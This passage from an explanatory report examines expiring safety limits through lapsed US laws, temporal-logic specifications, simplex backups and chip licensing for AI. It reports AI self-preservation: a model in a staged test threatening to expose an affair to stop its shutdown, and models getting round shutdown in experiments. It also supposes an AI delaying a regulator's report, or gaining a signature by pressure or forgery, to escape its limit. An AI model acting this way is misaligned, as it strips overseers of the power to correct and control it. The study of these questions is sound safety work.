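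A missed review can instead delay something one of the parties wants, as the "evaluate first" principle does. For the reservoir, an independent engineer could report every two years, and the regulator could have three months to answer each recommendation in writing. The company could not apply for any new use of the gates until the regulator answered, so the company would have a reason to press for a reply. The ceiling would remain in force throughout. But if the engineer recommended lowering it to 95, the company could still refuse, unless the original agreement let the regulator and the residents lower it without the company's consent.

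## What happens when a safety rule lapses?

If the reservoir's ceiling is an expiring constraint and the parties miss the date, the company's duty to keep the water below 100 ends immediately. The water may stay below that level for a while, because the company still employs the same engineers and wants to avoid a flood. It is hard to predict how long that caution would last without the rule. The best evidence comes from protective rules that have already lapsed, including security standards for American chemical plants and a nuclear arms treaty.

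### Chemical plants without inspections

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which took effect in 2007, aimed to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. About 3,200 of the 45,000 American facilities with hazardous chemicals counted as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each high-risk facility had to follow a security plan that met 18 standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was supposed to inspect it every two years.

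Congress had renewed the programme four times, according to the trade publication 3E. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it again. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a fast-track vote just before the Senate's summer recess, and the programme expired, although he could not have repealed it alone.

Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that CISA immediately cancelled upcoming inspections and told its roughly 100 inspectors that they could no longer process reports or deal with emails about the programme. The inspectors moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice service. Facilities no longer had to maintain their security plans or report their dangerous chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA also closed the online portal where companies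 had submitted the names of staff and visitors to be checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", because companies would hardly tear down their fences. Some did carry on as before. A security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said the company would keep its existing plans, but worried about firms under more financial pressure (Kinnard and Santana, *The US government is eager to restore powers*). The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a fence is of limited use unless the company keeps paying trained people to watch it. A year after the lapse, *State of Chemical Security*, a presentation for CISA (Murray, 2024), listed cuts to security staff and discontinued security measures among the effects on industry, but gave no figures for either.

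Companies could not replace the watchlist checks, because only the government can search the list. The companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed considered this their most serious loss. Over the life of the programme, CISA had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list, about one in 38,000. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, argued that CISA would probably have found another person on the list in the first four months of the lapse, when about 36,000 people went unchecked. At the historical rate, the chance of finding at least one was about 60%. By July 2024 the number of unchecked names had reached 100,000, which raises the chance to about 93%. But a person on the list is not necessarily planning an attack.

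The evidence on missed inspections is weaker. CISA estimated that it would have made 1,650 inspections in the first year. In the past, 35% of inspections had found at least one problem the facility had to fix, so CISA concluded that about 577 facilities might have an undiscovered security gap. This is a projection from the old rate, and CISA was campaigning to get the programme back. The true figure could be lower if most companies stayed careful, or higher if many cut their spending.

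Neither CISA nor GAO has reported an attack that the programme would have prevented, but CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed how the lapse affected security. The programme was still defunct that September, when GAO issued its report and recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff checked voluntarily. CISA's parent department rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, although the old checks had cost CISA only about $500,000 a year.

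### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other by protecting those that did from lawsuits, including antitrust claims. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that a few months earlier most people had expected Congress to renew it.

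Sharing remained legal after that date, but companies could no longer rely on the Act's protections, according to Inside Privacy. A former defence official cited by Baker McKenzie predicted that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security kept its sharing platform running. Congress restored the Act six weeks after the lapse, until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*

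The prediction seems to have been wrong. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, said he had not seen "too much change" a year after the first lapse. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. But his alliance's members had already chosen to share, so he was least likely to observe the firms that the uncertainty was most likely to put off.

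The Act has now lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long extension without new limits on government pressure over online speech, a dispute that has little to do with whether companies should share signs of cyberattacks.

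### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries agreed to in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

The treaty had lost much of its value by then, because the means of checking its limits ended before the limits did. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States later withheld some of its data in response.

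In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing. When the treaty ended, Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, better agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said later that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

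Such restraint is easier at first because either country would need months to load stored warheads onto a large number of missiles and years to build new missiles. But satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile the way inspectors could, so each side will find it harder to tell whether the other is still holding back.

### The end of the assault weapons ban

In 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on making and selling many semi-automatic weapons, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or resell anything made before the ban. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. The ban expired that September.

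Researchers disagree about what the ban achieved, and so about what effect its lapse had. Koper (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, found that criminals had used the banned guns in at most about 8% of gun crimes before 1994, and that large magazines from before the ban remained plentiful. Koper concluded that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, perhaps too small to measure reliably. By contrast, DiMaggio and colleagues (2019) found that deaths in mass shootings between 1981 and 2017 were about 70% less likely while the ban was in force.

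Both findings could be correct, because mass shootings account for a tiny share of gun deaths. But DiMaggio and colleagues mainly compared one period with others, so anything else that changed after 2004 could explain part of the difference. A few very deadly attacks also strongly affect the totals. In a review, the research organisation RAND rates the evidence on assault weapon bans and mass shootings as inconclusive.

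Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, used a better comparison. California kept its own ban after the federal one expired in 2004, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. If the federal ban had restricted the supply of guns to Mexico, its expiry should have had more effect near those three states than near California. Homicides did rise more in the Mexican municipalities near those three states. This is stronger evidence that a lapse did harm, though the harm was in another country and was greatest in areas with heavy drug trafficking.

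### How a gap does damage

People seem to give up protections roughly in order of what they cost to keep, starting with the most expensive. A chemical company can save a salary by dismissing a guard but saves nothing by removing a fence. Anything that depends on legal authority, such as an inspection or a watchlist check, stops on the first day, even if the company is willing to continue.

Staff can take longer to go. In September 2024, 14 months after the chemical standards lapsed, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security, according to GAO. A year later it had 52. GAO links the fall to the agency-wide staff cuts of 2025, but the lapse probably made the chemical security jobs easier to cut. CISA as a whole lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, while chemical security lost three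 quarters. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) also quotes a budget request that cited the end of the programme as a reason to cut 178 posts and $40 million.

Losing staff makes a gap harder to close. CISA used to carry out about 160 inspections a month, so even with all its former inspectors it would need 20 months to visit 3,200 facilities once. It would also have to find the facilities that have acquired dangerous chemicals since the rule lapsed, because it can no longer make them report this. Murray estimated that there were at least 200 of them in the first four months alone. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom at the agency to contact.

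The loss of data also makes it harder to learn from a lapse. GAO wanted to use the old inspection records to study the effects, but found that CISA no longer maintained them well enough for them to be reliable. If the reservoir company stopped recording water levels when its ceiling expired, the parties would have the same difficulty deciding whether to bring the ceiling back.

Expecting a rule to be renewed helps during a short lapse and can do harm during a long one. Companies have little reason to dismantle a security system they may soon need again, and CISA kept its inspectors ready. But the same expectation leaves people without a plan if the rule never returns. Seventeen months into the lapse, Chemical Facility Security News (2024) declared the programme dead and urged its supporters to build up the voluntary service instead.

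Others prepare before a rule lapses. In July 2025, seven months before New START expired, a US budget law provided $62 million to convert submarine launch tubes to take additional missiles. The law barred the government from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty's last day. Preparing this way is legal and can be prudent, but it can make the other side less willing to renew.

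Finally, some effects of a lapse remain after the rule is restored. A new assault weapons ban modeled on the 1994 law would exempt every gun sold since that law expired in 2004. The longer the gap, the less such a ban could achieve, even if Congress restored the original wording.

These mechanisms take time to have an effect, which helps explain why some lapses changed so little. The information-sharing law came back into force after six weeks, and Section 702 surveillance continued under existing court approvals.

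### Why a quiet gap proves little

The chemical standards were meant to prevent rare disasters, so three years would probably pass without one whether or not the standards were working. Paul might still reasonably ask what damage has occurred in the more than three years since they lapsed.

Suppose that, with the standards in force, terrorists would carry out a major attack on a chemical facility once every 50 years on average. The table gives the chance of no attack in three years, depending on how much the lapse changes that rate.

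| Effect of the lapse on the rate of attacks | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Doubles it | 89% |
| Triples it | 84% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 55% |

Someone who at first thought the lapse equally likely to have tripled the risk or had no effect should still put the chance that it tripled the risk at about 47% after three years without an attack. The absence of an attack counts against only the most alarming predictions. It is even weaker evidence if people are still benefiting from protections they built while the rule was in force, because the risk would then rise later.

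Smaller, more frequent signs of trouble are much more informative. CISA could have learned something within months by asking a random sample of facilities to let it repeat its old inspections, then comparing the share with security gaps to the previous 35%. Facilities with something to hide might have refused, but a high refusal rate would also have been a warning. Supporters of the information-sharing law could count how many threat reports companies submit, which would be better evidence than one leader's impression.

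### When software enforces the limit

A limit enforced by a machine can disappear without this delay. Suppose the ceiling exists only as a check in the software between the AI and the gates, and the check switches off at midnight on 31 December 2029. The AI aims to maximise the company's earnings, and a fuller lake helps it do that. If the level is 92 and the river adds 8 units a day, the AI can close the gates and raise the water to 100 after one day and 108 after two.

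Human operators who had worked under the ceiling for years would probably hesitate before doing this. The AI has no comparable habit unless its designers gave it one. A neural network trained under the ceiling might keep acting as if it still applied, but the parties couldn't rely on that, because their proof depended on the check.

The chemical companies also responded to the lapse in different ways, so some facilities stayed well protected. Copies of one AI system with the same expiry date would lose their limit at the same moment and, if they had the same goal, would probably respond alike. An AI that plans ahead might even prepare for the date. A grace period would delay the change without making it less abrupt. An expiring permission ends just as abruptly, as when a website's operator forgets to renew its security certificate, but the AI then stops.

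Restoring the check after two days would not restore the guarantee, because the original proof assumed that the water started at 100 or below, and it is now at 108. With 8 units a day still flowing in, the gates can lower the level by only 2 a day, so returning to 100 takes four days. During that time the valley's safety depends on the weather, and the verifier can't certify that the AI keeps the water within the ceiling because the water is already above it.

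Unlike CISA's inspectorate, the check and the verifier are software, so the company can store them and switch them back on in seconds without hiring or training anyone. To use them safely, it would need to know what had happened to the water and the gates while the software was off. The parties could therefore exempt the duty to measure and report from the expiry date, so that the records continue even if the ceiling lapses.

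## How is an expiry date written into a formal specification?

When a ceiling exists only as a check in software, its exact wording determines what the AI may do immediately after the end date. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Dalrymple and colleagues list it among the languages that could express a safety specification. They also give a purely technical reason for end dates, which is that engineers can more easily prove a system will stay safe for a limited period than prove it will stay safe forever.

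### Four ways to write the ceiling

Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as a water level. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) describes its main operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold throughout a stated interval, "eventually" requires it to hold at least once in the interval, and "until" requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. The reservoir parties could write their ceiling of 100 in several ways, with hours counted from the start of the agreement.

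| Formula | If no renewal has arrived by hour 24 |
|---|---|
| Always, from hour 0 to hour 24: level ≤ 100 | The ceiling ends. |
| Always, from hour 0 onwards: level ≤ 100 | The ceiling continues for good. |
| Level ≤ 100 until a signed renewal arrives | The ceiling continues while the parties wait. |
| Always, from hour 0 onwards: level ≤ 100. Always, from hour 24 onwards: if no signed renewal has arrived, the backup controls the gates | The ceiling continues, but the AI loses control of the gates. |

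The formula that stops applying at hour 24 is an expiring constraint, so a level of 150 at hour 25 would not violate it. The formula that transfers control of the gates to a backup is an expiring permission.

Some controllers drop expired rules on purpose. *Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes one that represents each requirement as a number that must not fall below zero. Once a requirement's end time passes, the controller sets its number to infinity so that the old requirement can't interfere with later tasks. This is sensible for a task such as reaching a room by noon, but if the requirement is a safety limit, the controller stops enforcing it as soon as it expires.

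The "until" formula keeps the ceiling in place if nobody acts, but the standard "until" operator also requires the renewal to happen. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines "eventually X" as "true until X". Since "true" always holds, this definition works only if "until" requires X to happen. If the renewal never arrives, the reservoir formula is therefore false, even if the water never rises above 50. The verifier would have to prove that people will sign, and an AI designed to make the formula true would have a reason to get the signature by pressure or forgery. The parties can avoid this by using a "weak until", which requires the ceiling to hold until a renewal arrives, or forever if none does. The software must still recognise a genuine signature and tell the time.

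### A ceiling that ends while the water is rising

Suppose the reservoir is smaller than in the earlier examples, so a storm can raise it by several units an hour. Its gates move slowly, so each hour the controller can slow the rise by at most 1 unit an hour. At hour 24 the level is 99 and rising at 6 units an hour. The level has never passed 100, so the AI has met the specification "always, from hour 0 to hour 24: level ≤ 100".

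The water can't stop there, however. Even if the controller slows it as hard as possible, the rate takes six hours to fall from 6 to 0. It averages 3 units an hour over that time, so the level rises by another 18 and peaks at 117. The general formula is the one for a car's braking distance:

further rise = rate² / (2 × braking) = 6² / (2 × 1) = 18

The water passes 100 about ten minutes after the specification ends. The verifier's result was correct, because the formula covered only the first 24 hours. With an unbounded "always", the verifier would have rejected any controller that could bring the water to 99 at that speed, since nothing could then keep it below 100. The end date created this gap. Even an ordinary controller could exceed the limit this way, because one designed to fill the lake quickly will naturally use all the room the formula allows.

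### Adding a terminal condition

The parties can close the gap by restricting the state of the reservoir at hour 24 as well as its level during the day. If the water is rising at that time, they can require:

level + rate² / (2 × braking) ≤ 100

The left-hand side is the peak the water would reach under full braking. If the water is steady or falling, a level of 100 or less is enough.

| Level at hour 24 | Rate of rise per hour | Lowest possible peak | Meets the terminal condition? |
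|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 6 | 117 | No |
| 90 | 5 | 102.5 | No |
| 80 | 6 | 98 | Yes |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | Yes |

The condition applies at a single moment, but it restricts the AI all day because the AI can't wait until the last minute to correct its course. While the water is rising, full braking keeps the predicted peak constant, and anything less makes it grow. If the predicted peak is above 100 at noon, then by hour 24 either the water will have passed 100 or the predicted peak will still be too high.

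The condition shows only that the water can be stopped in time, and something still has to stop it. If the gates stay where they are and the water keeps rising at 6 units an hour, it will go from 80 to above 100 in three hours and 20 minutes. Even if the new controller takes only half an hour to start, the water rises another 3 units first, and the peak becomes 101 instead of 98. The parties should therefore multiply the rate by the longest possible delay and add the result to the left-hand side of the condition.

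The right-hand side of the terminal condition should come from the rules that will apply next. A reservoir at 80 and rising at 6 meets the condition for another day under a ceiling of 100, but not under a new ceiling of 95. If a missed renewal would bring in a baseline ruleset with a ceiling of 80, a reservoir rising at 6 could be no higher than 62. The terminal condition therefore depends on the fallback ruleset, which someone has to choose beforehand.

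The guarantees Dalrymple proposed for ARIA, which run from a condition A at time *t*₀ to a condition B at time *t*₁, raise the same issue. B could be that the level has stayed at or below 100 since *t*₀. A day that met this condition would be safe, but it might leave the reservoir in a state from which no controller could guarantee another safe day. If B also includes the terminal condition, meeting B at the end of one day also meets A for the next, so engineers can link the guarantees.

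### The same problem in model predictive control

Control engineers already use terminal conditions in model predictive control, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A plan that covers only 24 hours could end with the water at 99 and rising fast. By the time the controller's plans covered the following hours, it might have no safe plan left.

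Engineers prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states from which some permitted action always leads back into the group. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses such a set to prove a property called recursive feasibility. As *Adaptive model predictive control for traffic signal timing with unknown demand* (2025) defines it, this means that if the controller can find a valid plan at the start, it can find one at every later time. The proof takes three steps:

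1. Start with a valid plan that ends in the terminal set.
2. Remove the step that the controller has just carried out.
3. Add a final step that keeps the system in the terminal set. The result is a valid plan for the next round.

For the reservoir, the terminal set contains every state that meets the terminal condition. From any of these states, the controller can brake fully until the water stops rising and then hold its level steady.

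A series of safety specifications can work the same way if each one ends in a state from which the system can meet the next. But a planning controller moves on to its next plan automatically, whereas people may fail to agree on their next specification. The reservoir therefore also needs a controller that can take over without their agreement.

### A backup that can always take over

The simplex architecture provides such a controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a high-performance main controller that normally runs the system, though engineers may not have fully verified it. A monitor watches for approaching violations, and a switch can transfer control to a simpler safety controller. In an automatic system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground, for example, the safety controller performs a preset roll and pull-up. *Certified Control* (2021) gives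 the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system within that set indefinitely. The definition accounts for the system's inertia. Designers commonly make the switch act before the system reaches the edge of the set, leaving a margin for how far it could move before the next check. For the reservoir, the recoverable states are exactly those that meet the terminal condition.

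A simplex system therefore needs only a small change to handle an expiring permission. Its switch already transfers control to the backup when the water gets too close to an unrecoverable state, and it can do the same when the expiry date passes without a renewal. Because the main controller must always leave the backup enough room to take over safely, the parties could also withdraw the permission early, for instance after an event trigger.

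This works only if the backup enforces the same ceiling as the main controller. Suppose the baseline ruleset requires the water to stay below 80. At noon the level could be 95 and steady, which is safe under the current rules but would violate the baseline as soon as the permission ended. The parties could either keep the water below 80 at all times or give the backup a set period to lower it.

A late renewal raises the question of when the main controller may take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup controller that lets the system settle first. Rapid switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. A renewal signed just after expiry should therefore restore the AI's authority, but not necessarily its control straight away.

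The main difficulty is working out which states are recoverable. For the reservoir this takes one line of algebra, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as a limit on simplex designs in general. The system will switch to its backup more often than necessary if engineers define the recoverable states too cautiously, and the guarantee fails if they include states from which the backup can't recover.

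Engineers can do some of this work while the system is running. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. Dalrymple cited the paper in the first ARIA thesis, which also called for a backup policy that performs less well than the main one but satisfies the specification in a wider variety of situations.

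These methods still need a model that can predict whether a sequence of commands is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Terminal conditions also become harder to write in these settings. If an AI agent's permission expires while it is moving a bank's records to a new database, stopping immediately could leave the accounts inconsistent, and there is no simple formula for how much time the agent needs to stop safely.

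### An AI that plans for the day after

A terminal condition deals with the momentum of the water, but not with other preparations an AI might make if it can predict the end date. Suppose the ceiling is an expiring constraint and the AI maximises the company's earnings over the coming month. On the last day, it can give up sales worth 1 to reserve extra space on the power lines. If the ceiling lapses, that space will let a fuller lake earn an extra 5, so reserving it is worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is above 20%. The reservation breaks no rule and leaves the water's level and rate of rise unchanged, so the terminal condition doesn't prevent it.

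The AI could also gain by making a lapse more likely. Suppose it could raise the chance of a lapse from 20% to 50% by delaying a report that the regulator needs. Its expected gain, after subtracting what it gives up to prepare, would rise from 0 to 1.5, so it would accept a loss of up to 1.5 to cause the delay.

Optimisation does not always lead to such behaviour. The AI has no reason to prepare in any of these cases:

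- Its objective ignores everything that happens after hour 24.
- Nothing it does beforehand affects what it can gain afterwards.
- It would keep the water below 100 even without the ceiling.
- A renewal is so likely that preparing isn't worth the cost.

Even without preparing, an AI that always takes the most profitable permitted action will raise the water once the ceiling lapses.

If the objective ends when the specification does, the AI no longer has a reason to prepare. But water left in the lake at hour 24 would be worth nothing to it, so it might release as much as possible on the last day to sell electricity. The parties would need to include a minimum lake level in the terminal condition as well as a maximum.

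A renewal that restores a limit is less drastic than a shutdown, but it could similarly give a patient AI agent a reason to interfere in advance. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, and prefers the button to stay unpressed, will try to prevent it from being pressed. More patient agents will give up more early on to influence the button later.

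Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments of this kind need strong assumptions about an agent's goals. Avoiding shutdown may help with one goal but harm another, such as respecting what people want. Similarly, an AI that gave enough weight to the safety of the people below the dam would keep the water low after the ceiling lapsed. So whether planning leads to danger depends on what the AI's objective includes, which the parties may not know well enough to rely on.

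The experiments Thorstad discusses tested shutdown, not a limit that expires while the AI keeps running. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can act ahead of a known deadline, at least in a staged scenario.

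In another experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. But when Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the behaviour. A direct test for expiring limits would give two copies of an agent the same limit, tell only one of them when it ends, and compare their behaviour before that date.

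### Would Thornley's proposal help?

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents not to care when they are shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

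In Thornley's example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown after its first time step. If it resists, it loses one paperclip.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown after one step | Total paperclips if shut down after one step | Total paperclips if shut down after two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total will resist shutdown. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each possible length of its life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life lasts one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it lasts two. Thornley proves that, given a few further assumptions about how competent agents choose, POST-agents won't resist shutdown if resisting has some downside. Thornley expects that condition to hold in almost all situations.

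The training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Thornley and coauthors reported in 2025 that the method worked in simple agents. The proofs cover agents that satisfy the conditions exactly but don't show that training would produce such agents at the scale of frontier models. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, as a group, substantially reduce performance.

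POST does not solve the problem of an expiring limit, because the AI continues to operate after the limit ends. Thornley shows this indirectly with a money-making agent that can earn either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Under the extra conditions that Thornley adds to make POST-agents useful, the agent waits for the $3. If a limit ends between the two payments, the agent prepares for that too, for the same reason. Neither waiting nor preparing changes how long the agent might operate, so its indifference between lengths does not prevent either.

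Thornley notes that similar conditions could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. For the reservoir, the contexts could be the different dates on which the ceiling might end. The AI would then have no reason to sacrifice anything to bring the end date forward, for instance by delaying the regulator's report. But it could still prepare for each possible date, because preparation would help it if the ceiling ended then.

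POST fits an expiring permission better, since the AI would not give anything up to avoid a shutdown on the expiry date. But Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, and deliberately lets agents protect themselves from other kinds of incapacity, such as being hit by a car. If an expired permission only confined the AI to a restricted mode, without sending that signal, the AI might treat the restriction as a kind of damage and try to avoid it.

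An AI that doesn't care about being shut down also can't be motivated by the prospect of renewal. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely instead of 1%, and would probably cost it a further $100. A POST-agent with no other reason to avoid theft steals the money, because that leaves it $1 richer however long it runs. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft. In the reservoir case, the threat of losing the permission would still influence the company, but the AI's good behaviour would have to come from its training and its specification.

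## How can software and chips enforce an expiry date?

An expiry date in a formal specification does nothing by itself. The reservoir company owns the computer that runs its AI, so if talks fail, it could set the computer's clock back or delete the check that hands the gates to the backup. The date binds the company only if the company can't switch off the mechanism that enforces it. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms for AI chips, but most haven't been built. Blockchain networks and websites have used machine-enforced expiry dates for years.

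### AI that can run only until a date

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose "mortal AI". The program would carry an expiry date and a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and, using its own clock, refuse to run the program after the expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar finite deployment period, but operators can extend it by verifying the system again. A date that nobody can extend prevents renewal out of habit, but it also stops safe and useful systems.

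Tegmark and Omohundro also describe chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. If each token expires soon after issue, the issuer can shut down every system that depends on the tokens by stopping the supply. They compare this to bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

Someone must decide who issues the tokens and who can change the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using "provable meta-contracts" for this. These are contracts that govern changes to other contracts and are enforced by secure hardware. A meta-contract for the reservoir could require all three parties to sign any change to the ceiling, and could end the AI's authority unless they all sign a renewal. The hardware could confirm that the signatures were genuine, but could not check whether the signers had thought about the decision.

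*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a software system that enforces a deadline on an AI agent. The agent is confined to a program called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent proves that the action complies with the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI has 30 days to book a three-night trip for a family and obtain a visa. It may commit up to €2,000 of the family's money, and the Airlock holds a separate €300 fee. If the deadline passes first, the Airlock automatically ends the contract and refunds the fee.

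The example also shows why a contract needs a terminal condition. The refund covers only the fee, and nothing in the contract cancels hotels the agent has already booked. The family could end up with no visa and up to €2,000 in bookings, even though the agent followed every clause.

### Licences that run out

A regulator could stop a chip remotely by not renewing its licence, if the chip is designed to stop when the licence expires. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a shutdown command, but blocking messages wouldn't keep the chip running without a new licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

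This approach, called offline licensing, doesn't require an internet connection, because the owner can carry a licence to the chip on a storage device. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device:

1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and grants an allowance of work, measured in ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
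2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the licence number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the number, so that the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

A licence that allows a fixed amount of work has no fixed expiry date. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ ticks, which a chip running at 1.7 billion ticks a second would use up in about a week. If the owner ran the chip only half the time, the licence would last two weeks, and on an idle chip it would never run out. Owners could also stockpile unused licences and keep running their chips for a while after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences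 before they issue more.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that continues at reduced capacity as an alternative to stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A calculation that normally takes a day would take more than three months, which would make training a large model impractical but might let the owner recover data.

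A firmware check is a single target for an attacker with physical access to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which controls an essential operation and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

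The regulator's signing key would remain a weak point. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping several backups and requiring independent parties to sign together. A broken network connection could also stop compliant chips, so each licence should last for days, long enough to deliver a new one by another route.

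### Rules that expire on the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control what a chip may do, as well as whether it may run, which is all a licence controls. ARIA commissioned three reports to explore this design, which places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. This processor could, for example, block any training run above a certain size. It could also prove to a rival country that a company had followed a rule without revealing how the company's model works.

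Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how several countries could keep the rules up to date:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, agree on a new set of rules, and every one of them signs it.
2. The rules include their own lifetime, for example three months, which a clock inside the device tracks.
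3. Owners install the new rules before the old ones expire.
4. If an owner doesn't, the device locks down or reverts to a baseline ruleset.
5. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

A limited lifetime prevents owners from avoiding a stricter rule by never installing it. It also lets approvers fix mistakes. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with lifetimes of about a month, while faults are most likely, and lengthening them later.

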